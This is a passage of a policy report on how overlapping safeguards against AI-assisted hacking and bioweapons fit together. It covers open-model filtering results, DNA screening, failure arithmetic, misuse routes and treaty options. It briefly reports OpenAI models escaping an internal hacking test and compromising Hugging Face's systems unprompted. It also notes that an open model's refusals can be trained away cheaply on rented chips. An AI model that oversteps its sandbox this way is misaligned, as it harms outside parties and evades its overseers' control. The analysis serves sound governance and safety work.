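|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released, after filtering | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without filtering | 90.5% |

Filtering doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5 to 19 per cent of tasks. But it removed only 9.5 percentage points, about a sixth, of the 57.2-point gain that the new model would otherwise have made over its predecessor. Someone who wanted the strongest open hacking tool on this list could have used DeepSeek's model instead.

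The modest effect doesn't prove that filtering is hopeless, because K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of K3 and the filter came too late to remove anything K3 had already learned. Hacking is also hard to filter because it overlaps so much with programming, which Moonshot wanted to keep. Dangerous biology may be easier to separate. In August 2025, researchers from the non-profit EleutherAI and the British institute reported that they had filtered such material from the entire training of small models. The models lost little general ability and resisted a good deal of later training meant to restore the missing knowledge. But they could still use the information if someone supplied it in a prompt, so an attacker with the right documents could partly undo the benefit.

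Moonshot justified releasing a model that still solved 81 per cent of the tasks by saying that closed models could do more. ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) reports that the company does not want its open releases to push hacking ability beyond what existing models can already do. Few open developers have a public principle, but Moonshot's sets no fixed limit. Each time a closed developer releases a model that is better at hacking, with filters and identity checks, the principle allows Moonshot to release a more capable open model without them.

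The Chinese government may impose a firmer limit. In October it proposed banning exports of technology for generating malicious software with AI and restricting exports of tools that find software flaws. It is unclear whether publishing a general-purpose model would count as exporting such a tool.

### The case for open release

Open models have large benefits. AISI warns about their risks but relies on them for some of its own safety research. Researchers need a model's weights to study its inner workings, and a hospital can run an open model on its own computers without sending patients' records to anyone. Nobody can take an open model away from its users, which mattered more after June 2026, when Anthropic's customers lost access to Fable overnight because of a dispute between the company and the US government.

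Competition is another benefit. Running one of AISI's long hacking exercises cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus models, $46 with Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The cheaper models weren't always as good. Their low prices still put pressure on the few companies that lead the field and make AI affordable to more people, but they also lower attackers' costs.

The most disputed argument for open models is that they help defenders. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during the incident at the centre of California's investigation of OpenAI. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, thinks systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Moonshot argues that open models let more organisations check old software that rarely gets a security review. Henry Papadatos of the non-profit SaferAI replies that a ransomware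 gang can change its tactics within a week, which is faster than a hospital can adapt.

Both have a point, and which is right probably depends on how quickly defenders can act on what they find. A software company can fix a flaw and send the fix to millions of computers within days. Nobody can do the same for the human immune system, so the argument from defence is much weaker for models that could help someone make a pathogen. How much such a model would help also matters.

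### What novices did in a laboratory

The best public evidence on that question comes from a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Of these, 77 could use the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025, with the developers' safety filters off, while the other 76 had the internet but no AI. Both groups worked in a real laboratory in Massachusetts, in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

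The participants tried five tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a stand-in. Nobody taught them the methods or told them which supplies to use. The staff who judged their samples did not know which group had produced each one.

| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
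| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference was statistically significant. Among participants who attended nearly every session, the AI group did significantly better at growing cells (79.7 per cent against 62.5 per cent). The AI group also generally got further through the intermediate steps. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because it is easier to learn a manual skill by watching someone do it.

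The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn novices into competent virologists, but weak evidence that they gave no help, because so few people in either group finished. The researchers had expected 18.8 per cent of the internet group to complete the core tasks. At the rate they saw, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting an effect even if AI had doubled the odds of success.

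The result also does not apply to the models of late 2026, which are much more capable, or to people who already have laboratory training. Hong and colleagues point out that experts can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question, which novices often cannot do. Anthropic's exercise with Mythos 5.2, described earlier, found large time savings on difficult scientific work, though it assessed written reports, not laboratory results. However, the trial left out some obstacles a real attacker would face, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory.

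### Checks on DNA orders

One of those obstacles is getting the DNA. Laboratories commonly order it online from specialist companies. A company that screens its orders compares the requested sequence with sequences from dangerous organisms, checks who the customer is and asks for an explanation if something looks wrong. These checks don't depend on whether the customer got advice from a closed model, an open one or a textbook, so they work equally well after a model's weights are public.

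No US federal statute requires DNA sellers to screen orders. The government issued voluntary guidance in 2010, and in 2024 it required recipients of federal research funding to buy from companies that screen. In May 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace that framework within 90 days. They missed the deadline by about 15 months.

The new policy appeared on 5 November 2026. Federally funded researchers will have to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from officially approved suppliers, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by the journal Science. The suppliers must verify their customers and screen their orders. The requirements take effect in stages over 340 days, until October 2027. That period is longer than any estimate above of how far open models trail closed ones.

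Several groups are outside the policy:

- researchers and companies without federal funding;
- buyers in other countries;
- owners of benchtop machines already in use, since manufacturers may offer to buy these back but don't have to.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology has to make the screening system work, but the government has not given it funding to match. Drew Endy of Stanford University still regards the move from voluntary to verified screening as real progress. Hopkins (2026) argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that American purchasing rules may also spread screening abroad, because foreign suppliers want to sell to American laboratories.

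The European Union does not appear to have a general screening requirement in force either. Its export rules require a licence to send genetic material from certain pathogens out of the EU, but they do not require companies to screen ordinary orders from customers within the EU. The European Commission proposed mandatory screening in December 2025 as part of a Biotech Act, which does not seem to have become law. Britain has had voluntary screening guidance since 2024. Many European sellers follow industry standards for screening, but sellers can generally operate without it.

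According to Bergeson and Hutton's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026), U.S. Senator Tom Cotton's Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act would close the largest gap by having the Commerce Department require all sellers to screen both orders and customers. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* urges Congress to act. AI companies and scientists made the same request in an open letter in June.

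Cost, the usual objection to such a mandate, looks like a weak one here. *Competitive Compliance* (Hovde, Weathers and Franz, 2026) cites a British analysis that found about £3.50 of security benefit for every £1 spent on screening. That estimate depends heavily on how likely one thinks an attack is, but the cost is modest. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) describes the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio's goal of having more than 80 per cent of suppliers screen by 2030. Meeting that goal could still leave up to a fifth of suppliers not screening.

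### Laboratories, detection and vaccines

Laboratory controls are aimed at people who would work with dangerous organisms. American laboratories that hold pathogens on a federal list must register, secure the pathogens and have the government vet their staff. These controls make it harder to steal a pathogen or misuse a good laboratory, but they do little about someone who works in an unregistered one. They also protect less against a trained insider, who has already passed vetting and may gain more from an AI model than a novice would.

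Detection and medical defences limit the harm if everything else fails. Hospitals and sewage testing can reveal an unusual disease early, and genetic analysis may help show where it came from. The risk of being identified may deter some attackers, as Pearson's web of deterrence assumed. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to The Apollo Program for Biodefense* (July 2026) called for investment in all of these, and in AI to speed them up.

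Vaccines still take a long time to develop and make. The first thoroughly tested Covid-19 vaccine won approval in Britain in December 2020, a record of almost 11 months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. An international coalition, CEPI, wants to cut the time to 100 days, but factories would still need longer to make enough doses. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University considers DNA screening necessary but only one tool among many, and wants more money for vaccine research and hospital preparedness. Both also help against natural epidemics, so the spending isn't wasted if no attack ever comes.

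A RAND report of August 2026 considers the AI and biological sides together. According to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), the report proposes nine strategies against a range of people who might use AI to design and release a biological weapon. It treats the danger as potentially catastrophic but manageable if governments, scientists, health services and technology companies all do their part. It makes sense to consider different attackers separately because the barriers affect them so differently. DNA screening is a serious obstacle for a novice with a downloaded model but no laboratory, but a state weapons programme can make its own DNA and employ its own experts, so disease surveillance, vaccines and the threat of retaliation matter much more against it.

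## Whether the layers work together

Several imperfect barriers can make a strong defence if they fail in different ways. All five AI layers have gaps, so much of their combined strength depends on whether one trick can get past several of them, and whether someone stopped by one barrier can find a route around it.

### The arithmetic of layers

Suppose an attacker has to get past five layers and each one lets through 20 per cent of attempts. (The percentages here are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones.) If the layers fail independently, the chance of passing all five is the product of the separate chances:

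0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.00032, or 0.032 per cent

That is about one attempt in 3,000. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the same formula and says that everyone recommends layers without calculating how much each one helps.

Now add a 10 per cent chance of one fault that defeats all five layers at once:

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.00032 ≈ 0.1003, or about 10 per cent

The defence is now about 300 times worse. Improving the individual layers hardly helps, because one attempt in ten would still succeed even if every layer were otherwise perfect.

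Reliability engineers call this a common-cause failure. At the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in 2011, the tsunami disabled 12 of the 13 emergency diesel generators. Having 13 gave the plant ample backup if generators broke down one at a time, but not if a flood hit them together. Engineers therefore estimate shared faults separately. In the beta-factor model, which Karl Fleming developed for reactors in the 1970s, a fixed fraction of each component's failures comes from a cause that disables all of them. If that fraction is only a tenth, the five layers above let through about 2 per cent of attempts, roughly 60 times as many as if they failed independently.

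Layers can also fail together even when no single fault affects them all, because attackers differ in skill. Suppose half of attackers get past each layer 35 per cent of the time and the other half only 5 per cent. The average success rate per layer is still 20 per cent, but the chance that an attacker passes all five rises to 0.26 per cent, eight times the original figure. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) raises the same doubt about independence for the technical methods meant to keep AI systems under control.

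All of this assumes that the attacker has to face every layer. If another route to the same harm has only one layer, an attacker who knows about it has a 20 per cent chance of success, however well defended the first route is. Adding a sixth layer to the first route would cut the chance of success there from 0.032 to 0.0064 per cent but leave the attacker's best chance at 20 per cent. The extra layer might still stop somebody, because real attackers do not always know the easiest route and the routes differ in the resources they require, but it would be a poor use of effort.

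### Four routes to misuse

Someone who wants an AI model's help to make a weapon or attack computers can use a hosted model, download an open-weight one, or train or adapt a model on rented computing power or their own chips.

| Route | Chip export controls | Cloud customer checks | Developer frameworks | Government testing | National laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | No effect on the user | None | Refusals, filters, bans and vetting | Often before release, by agreement | Duties on large developers |
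| Open-weight model | Almost none, since two servers can run one | None at this scale | Only before the developer publishes the weights | Possible, but nobody can recall the copies | Duties on the original developer, if a law covers it |
| Rented computing | Indirect, through the data centre's own purchases | Licence for customers from certain countries, above about 758 H100s | None, unless the customer has its own | None, unless the customer volunteers | Mostly above the computing thresholds |
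| Own chips | Strict for buyers in China, loose for Americans | None | None, unless the owner has its own | None, unless the owner volunteers | Mostly above the computing thresholds |

The same person regularly faces several layers only on the hosted route. Attackers can also combine the other routes. For example, someone could download an open model and rent eight H100s for a week to train away its refusals. This would cost about $2,700 at the $2 per chip-hour assumed earlier and fall far below every threshold in the table.

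The easiest route depends on who is attacking. A small group cannot train a frontier model, so it can realistically either trick a hosted model or wait some months for an open one of similar ability. A government can buy or smuggle chips and train its own. The chips may stay in use even if American officials discover that they reached a data centre without the necessary licence. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement* explains that the May 2026 guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does not require the data centre to switch them off, at least until BIS gives further notice.

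In biology, an attacker who takes any of the four routes still needs materials and a laboratory. This is the best argument for spending money on DNA screening. If screening stops four dangerous orders in five, it cuts an attacker's chances to a fifth on every route that involves ordering DNA, including the easiest. Another filter on a hosted model protects against only one route. Hacking has no comparable bottleneck, although defenders who fix their software quickly provide some of the same protection.

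### What the layers have in common

False identities are one plausible reason that several layers could fail together. The Frontier Model Forum notes in its list of safeguards against biological misuse that people can get past an AI developer's identity checks with stolen identities, and past a biological supplier's checks with stolen credentials or shell companies. A criminal who took over a real virologist's identity could use the same name, university and publications to get looser filters on a hosted model and to obtain DNA, even though separate companies run the two checks. The layers would be more independent if the supplier telephoned the university and shipped only to its laboratory, because it would then be checking something the AI developer had not.

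The US Commerce Department is a larger shared dependency. BIS, one of its agencies, controls chip exports, wrote to Anthropic in June and administers the rule on rented computing. The law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg says BIS also proposed the 2024 plan for cloud identity checks, which was never finalised. According to Lawfare, the department blocked sales of advanced chips to China with the same legal tool it later used on Anthropic's models. The department also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models, and the standards agency that has to make the new DNA screening system work.

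Having one department responsible for so much makes some connections easier. For example, the H200 policy requires Chinese chip buyers to screen their remote users, which ties a chip licence to a customer check. But the department's decisions have not been very coherent. It restricted access to two models in June, and Morrison Foerster reports that in November it deleted the export category for trained model weights along with most of the Diffusion Rule.

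One political bargain can also weaken several layers. In November 2025, as part of a trade truce with China, BIS suspended for a year a rule that had extended its blacklist to companies at least half owned by those already on it. Shell companies conceal their ownership, which both chip sellers and data centres have to check. The concentration isn't complete, since the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the writing of the November rule and the National Security Agency decides which models the June order covers, but all of them answer to the same president.

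The layers also depend on developers' own tests. If a company's testers prompt a model badly and underestimate how much it helps with a pathogen, the company will choose weaker safeguards. The same mistake will appear in its report to the European AI Office and in the summary it publishes in California. The AI Office and the safety institutes can run their own tests, but they often have less time with the model and fewer people who know how to draw out its full capabilities. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) warns that technical expertise in advanced AI remains concentrated in a handful of companies while the government tries to catch up.

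Regulators also rely on developers for basic figures. Ansari finds that the European Union, the United States and Britain all lack an independent technical way to verify how much computation a developer used in training. An understated figure could therefore keep a model out of the European category for systemic risk. Outside estimates are too rough to settle cases near the category's threshold.

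Outside evaluators should make the tests more independent, but there are few of them. METR works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, and it also proposed the kind of framework both companies use. Demand for evaluators is about to rise sharply. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December. The White House published the commitment on 3 December, four weeks before that deadline. The commitment is voluntary and sets no date for the audits themselves. Illinois will also require yearly audits from 2028.

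An evaluator that works for several companies can notice when one of them is unusually careless. But if its tests miss a problem, they may miss it at every client. Common standards would carry a similar risk. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* describes the three companies' plan for their own standards body, without government oversight, which they hope to launch by early 2027. Common standards would make the companies' results easier to compare and might well improve the weaker tests. They would also make it more important for someone outside the group to test models differently.

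### Who hears about a problem

If an American cloud company suspects a customer of training a model to write attack code, it can close the account and call the police or the Commerce Department, but no general rule requires it to report the customer. No agency is responsible for comparing its suspicion with those of other cloud companies. If the customer moves to a competitor, the competitor starts without knowing about the suspicion.

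Incident reports are shared a little more widely. If a developer reports a serious incident to California's Office of Emergency Services, SB 53 lets the office pass the report to the governor, the legislature, the federal government and other state agencies, but does not list foreign governments. The European AI Office can share confidential information with regulators outside the Union if they have a confidentiality agreement, but it appears to have none with California. Both regulators might still learn of the incident, because a large developer that sells in both places may have to report to both. Other developers whose models have the same weakness might not learn of it, and neither might the companies that sell DNA.

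The most developed channel among AI companies belongs to the Frontier Model Forum. Its six members, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed a voluntary agreement in March 2025. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists three kinds of information that they can exchange:

- weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks and poisoned training data;
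- threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it;
- dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks.

A company that receives the information may use it only for safety and security purposes, such as improving its filters, tests or incident plans. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reports that members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks and used the channel to develop guidance and test data for risky questions in biology and cybersecurity. The Forum says this has led to concrete improvements, but it has not published examples that outsiders could check.

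Amazon, Google and Microsoft are also the three largest cloud companies, so the Forum already connects the biggest providers of rented computing power with the developers of the leading closed models. But the agreement is about dangers to and from frontier models, and the suspicious customer in the example is building its own model, so that customer probably falls outside all three categories. Widening the agreement to include suspicious computing customers would be a simple improvement, although the companies would need to protect the privacy of innocent customers.

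Chinese developers, which make the leading open-weight models, are outside the Forum, as are Hugging Face and xAI's parent, SpaceX. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the company's models broke out of an internal hacking test and compromised Hugging Face's systems without being told to target them. A channel among six developers does not help much if the victim of an incident is outside it. The Forum plans to try sharing information with non-members, beginning with other frontier developers.

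In May 2026 the Forum was also still exploring how to share information with governments. Hersman (2026), in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, describes how this gap affected events in June, when the Commerce Department acted on Amazon's discovery about Fable. The two sides had no shared set of facts or agreed procedure, so they made up the rules as they went, in what she calls a "pickup game". Amazon and Anthropic both belonged to the Forum, and its agreement covers jailbreaks, but it is unclear whether the finding passed through the Forum before it reached the government. Just Security notes that the government does not publish letters like the one it sent to Anthropic, so other developers could not learn from that letter which weakness to look for.

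Hersman, a former director of the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, proposes a permanent AI Threat Fusion Center through which intelligence agencies and AI developers would exchange classified information. The agencies would tell developers what real weapons programmes and terrorists are trying to do, so that developers could design better filters. Developers would report suspicious requests and worrying test results, which the centre could not use to punish them. She would start with biology, because companies and officials have well-used channels for cyberattacks but none for biological threats.

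Her proposal has some limits. Only American citizens could get the necessary security clearances, and many AI researchers are foreign. The promise not to punish companies would encourage them to speak openly, but it could leave a regulator unaware of a danger that another part of the government knew about.

The Internet Governance Project's *Defending Cyberspace* (2026) is much more sceptical of government hubs. It criticises the clearinghouse for AI cybersecurity in the June executive order and points to the weak record of Automated Indicator Sharing, an existing federal system for exchanging signs of cyberattacks. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found that the number of indicators shared through it fell by 93 per cent between 2020 and 2022. The project also rejects the idea that antitrust law prevents companies from sharing cybersecurity information, since federal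 agencies have said for over two decades that legitimate exchanges are lawful.

The project seems to be right about antitrust, and the Forum's agreement is good evidence for it. Hersman's point about export law is harder to answer. A developer that discovers its model can explain a step in making a weapon may commit an offence by sending the details to the wrong person, so its lawyers will probably advise it to send nothing. A trusted recipient with clear legal authority would solve that problem. Its staff would still have to do something useful with the information, and the record of the older system gives reason for concern about that.

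### Layers that hinder each other

Mandatory reporting can discourage voluntary sharing. The Forum warns that companies will tell their peers less if what they say can trigger a legal duty to report. It wants laws to separate formal reports of serious incidents from informal exchanges about near misses. The concern is valid, though it also suits companies that would prefer fewer duties. Legislators could address it by protecting what companies share with each other while still requiring them to report the underlying incident.

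The government has also penalised a developer for limiting how people use its models. When Anthropic kept its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, the Pentagon gave it a supply-chain designation. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* recounts that in February 2026 President Trump also ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's models. Limits on use are a normal part of a safety framework, and other developers might now hesitate to impose limits that an important customer dislikes.

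The June letter also worked against American chip policy. The administration wants other countries to build on American technology, partly because their dependence gives Washington influence over them. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) argues that cutting off foreign users gave them a reason not to. A US licence requirement still barred citizens of Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand from using Fable on 23 June, when Muncaster (2026), in *Five Eyes Group Issues Urgent Call to Tackle Frontier AI Threats*, reported a rare joint appeal from the intelligence partnership those four countries form with the United States.

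Rivalry over chips makes it harder for the United States and China to exchange information about safety. At their first formal meeting on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, Chinese officials used part of the time to protest against American restrictions. The Forum's channel has also become part of the rivalry. Ghaffary and Eastland (2026) reported in April that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using it to share information about Chinese companies that copy their models' abilities by distillation. This sharing has a safety purpose, because a copy may lack the original's filters. But Moonshot, one of the companies that would most need to hear about a newly discovered danger, seems unlikely to join a group that is trying to catch it.

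Countries can cooperate even with export controls in place. Western governments restricted sales of advanced technology to the Soviet Union throughout the Cold War, and still worked with it to eradicate smallpox and negotiate the Biological Weapons Convention. Neither side would lose much of its lead in a narrow exchange about jailbreaks or biological tests. For now, governments seem more interested in securing their own technology. EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026) relays a report that nine governments agreed in November to protect AI technologies and supply networks from risks involving China.

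### A patchwork built for other ends

These measures can look like a patchwork. The chip rules serve national advantage, the June order is about cybersecurity, and the Forum's channel partly protects its members' business. Nobody designed the layers to fit together, and the grid of routes is roughly what one would expect from that history.

But biosecurity's web also grew piecemeal. Governments founded the Australia Group in 1985 to stop Iraq from buying ingredients for chemical weapons, and extended it to biology only in the early 1990s. Public health agencies built disease surveillance to catch natural outbreaks. Feakes and colleagues cite the historian Nicholas Sims, who described the treaty's regime as a product of "cumulative diplomacy and accretion". They add that in the 1990s few people or agencies within any government had an overview of all the measures against biological weapons.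 By that standard, the present muddle in AI governance is fairly normal, and a measure's original purpose doesn't reliably predict what it may later contribute.

The comparison is less reassuring about how quickly cooperation develops. The Red Cross's complaint about poor cooperation came in 2003, three decades after the treaty opened for signature. The treaty's members waited until 2006 to agree to set up a small support unit in Geneva and encourage each state to name a contact point. Governments could copy these modest steps for AI within months by agreeing who in each safety institute, regulator and cloud company should receive an urgent warning. They have more reason to hurry than the biologists did, because a downloadable model may have by next summer an ability that only a closed model has today.

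## What is missing without a verified international ban

Most of the biological web rests on a treaty that bans biological weapons and a Security Council resolution that obliges every government to pass laws against them. Frontier AI has no equivalent of either. Specialists disagree about whether it needs them, and the history of biological weapons partly supports both sides.

### What the biological ban provides

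Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention prohibits members from possessing biological weapons in any circumstances. No government now openly claims a right to such weapons. The Soviet Union had to hide its programme, and Russia could not defend it as legitimate once others knew about it.

Article IV of the BWC obliges each member to prohibit and prevent, on its own territory, whatever the treaty forbids. That leaves gaps where a government has not joined or has not passed the necessary laws. The Security Council tried to close these gaps with Resolution 1540, which it adopted unanimously in April 2004, seven months after President George W. Bush asked for such a measure. Because the Council acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, the resolution binds every UN member, including Israel, which has never joined the BWC.

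Under the resolution, each state must outlaw private groups' making, acquiring or using nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and helping or financing anyone who tries. It must also guard the relevant materials and control their export. A committee collects national reports and matches states that need help with states that offer it. The committee can't punish anyone, and many countries' laws are still incomplete.

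The BWC also gives its members grounds for accusing one another. In 2022 Russia alleged that the United States was running a military biological programme in Ukraine. It called a meeting of members under Article V and then complained to the Security Council under Article VI, which no state had used before. Only Russia and China voted for an investigation, so the proposal failed. The case shows that a state can use the procedure for propaganda, but the United States had to answer the charge in front of the other members, under a rule they had all accepted.

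If a government learned that a foreign company was training a frontier model without testing it for dangerous abilities or protecting it from theft, the government could protest, but it could not name an international rule that the company's home country had broken. When Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of copying Fable's abilities, he had no treaty to cite either.

The gap is narrower for misuse than for loss of control. Someone who makes a pathogen with a chatbot's help breaks the same laws as someone who uses a textbook, and the Budapest Convention of 2001 requires its members to make hacking a crime. These rules apply to the attacker and mostly not to the developer. Article III of the BWC forbids members to help anyone make biological weapons, but nobody has tested whether allowing the release of a model could count as help. Loss of control violates no agreed rule, because no treaty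 requires a developer to be able to stop a system it has built.

### What governments have agreed on AI

At the first global summit on AI safety, held at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) notes that the signatories, including the United States and China, acknowledged the risks of both intentional misuse and unintentional misalignment. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks. Later hosts gave more attention to economic benefits. The Paris declaration of February 2025, which the United States and Britain declined to sign, is not binding, and neither are the earlier declarations.

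The United Nations has a scientific panel and a forum on AI. The General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026, with the United States voting against. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes the panel's co-chair, computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, as saying science cannot currently guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm, "either on its own or due to malicious users". The panel also warned that governments that wait for conclusive evidence may get it too late to act on it.

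The panel's report came out a few days before the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a two-day meeting of governments, companies, academics and civil society groups in Geneva in July, according to Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026). New co-chairs are preparing a second Dialogue, and the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) suggests they build it around the panel's findings. Neither the panel nor the Dialogue can make rules, but the panel could help governments agree on what the dangers are, which they would have to do before they could ban anything.

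The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened the first binding treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. Parties to the treaty must ensure that the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The treaty excludes national defence, lets parties exempt activities that protect national security, and gives them some choice in how they apply it to private companies. It requires them to consider whether some uses of AI need a ban, but does not ban any. It takes effect only after five ratifications, which it had not reached by the end of 2025.

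The most important talks are between the United States and China, because most frontier developers are in those two countries. At their Washington summit in September 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold a further dialogue in November (Wu, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said before their next meeting that he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. But Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

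Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese account, Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports Xi saying that the two countries should ensure AI "always remains under human control", but does not mention an agreement about military decisions. Neither government has explained how the understanding will work, as Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

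| Instrument | What it asks of governments | Binding | Checks by outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| BWC | Never to develop or hold biological weapons, and to ban them at home | Yes | None |
| Resolution 1540 | To keep weapons of mass destruction from private groups | Yes, on all UN members | A committee reviews national reports |
| Council of Europe convention | To keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and law | On states that ratify it, once in force | Members report to one another |
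| AI summit declarations | To recognise risks and cooperate | No | None |
| UN panel and Dialogue | To consider evidence and talk | No | None |
| US–Chinese understandings | To talk, report incidents and keep humans in military decisions | No | None |

In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people, including several Nobel laureates, called on governments to agree by the end of 2026 on "red lines" that AI must never cross. Less than four weeks before that deadline, governments are not close to an agreement.

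### A regime complex, a treaty or national power

Some scholars think it is a mistake to wait for a single agreement. In *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace argued that the world will probably get a regime complex instead, which is a set of overlapping institutions that deal with one subject without any of them being in charge. In their view, AI presents too many different problems for one body, because assessing the science, setting technical standards, limiting military dangers and sharing the benefits each need different members and skills. A group of willing countries can start on one of these tasks without waiting for everyone else, and if one institution fails, the others can carry on.

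The idea of a regime complex is close to that of a web of prevention, and it describes the present situation well. Its supporters accept that overlapping bodies can duplicate work or contradict one another. More seriously, these bodies can do a great deal and still fail to address the most dangerous activity, because none of them has to take responsibility for it.

People who expect AI to cause a catastrophe usually want a treaty with inspections. Wasil and colleagues studied five security agreements and concluded that verification will probably be necessary for any international agreement on AI, since no country will give up a strategic advantage on trust. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) goes further and describes a "Compute Pause Button", a worldwide system for preventing training runs above an agreed size. One of the paper's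 contributors works for PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to frontier development.

The proposal combines legal limits, a registry that tracks chips from the factory to the data centre, and hardware that stops working when it reaches a computing cap or lacks a valid licence. Al Ramiah and colleagues compare the system to income tax, where legislators set the rate, employers withhold the money before paying workers, and auditors later look for cheating. They argue that if any part of the proposal is missing, the others fail. They also admit that the political will and some of the technology do not exist yet.

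Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit, published a draft treaty in November 2025 that would set such a limit by banning training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. By the formula used earlier for training computation, DeepSeek's V3 model of 2024 used more than three times that amount. The ban would therefore go well beyond slowing the frontier and forbid companies from repeating work they have already done.

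The Trump administration relies mainly on national measures. Kratsios told the Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. Bessent said after the Shenzhen meeting that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks was for American laboratories to keep their lead. A related objection to a treaty is that if the United States observed its limits and China secretly broke them, China would gain an advantage.

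Ambassador Mahley made much the same argument against the BWC protocol in 2001, saying it would "do little to deter those countries seeking to develop biological weapons". The argument is strong against a treaty without inspections, as the Soviet case shows, but weaker against one with good inspections, which are meant to catch members that do not comply. An American lead also does not protect anyone from an American company that loses control of its own model. Even against misuse, the lead helps only for the months until a Chinese developer publishes a model of similar ability.

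### What the biological record supports

Pearson's original web of prevention included a verified treaty, which counts against citing biology as proof that distributed governance can work without one. Dando and Whitby (2024), two of his later colleagues at the University of Bradford, call the BWC "a crucial component of the Web of Prevention" in *The Chemical Weapons Convention as a Model for WMD Elimination* and find it hard to avoid the conclusion that its weakness has wasted two decades.

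Dando and Whitby are not neutral, since the Bradford group wrote dozens of papers for the diplomats who negotiated the protocol. No one can know what the protocol would have achieved. They themselves say it was meant to make members' activities more transparent, so that confidence in their compliance would grow over time, and was never meant to provide full verification. That is a more modest benefit than catching a secret weapons programme, and twenty years of greater transparency might have changed little in a country determined to cheat.

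Their account of how the protocol failed is more persuasive because it draws on Mahley's own recollections from 2010. He wrote that the protocol was never a priority for senior American leaders. Government agencies worked out why other countries' proposals were unacceptable, but nobody put the same effort into designing a version the United States could accept. Washington rejected verification, and the stalemate lasted until 2022, when it said it was willing to explore "possible verification measures" again. AI verification could stall in the same way if governments conclude that a treaty is impossible before anyone has funded the research that might make it possible.

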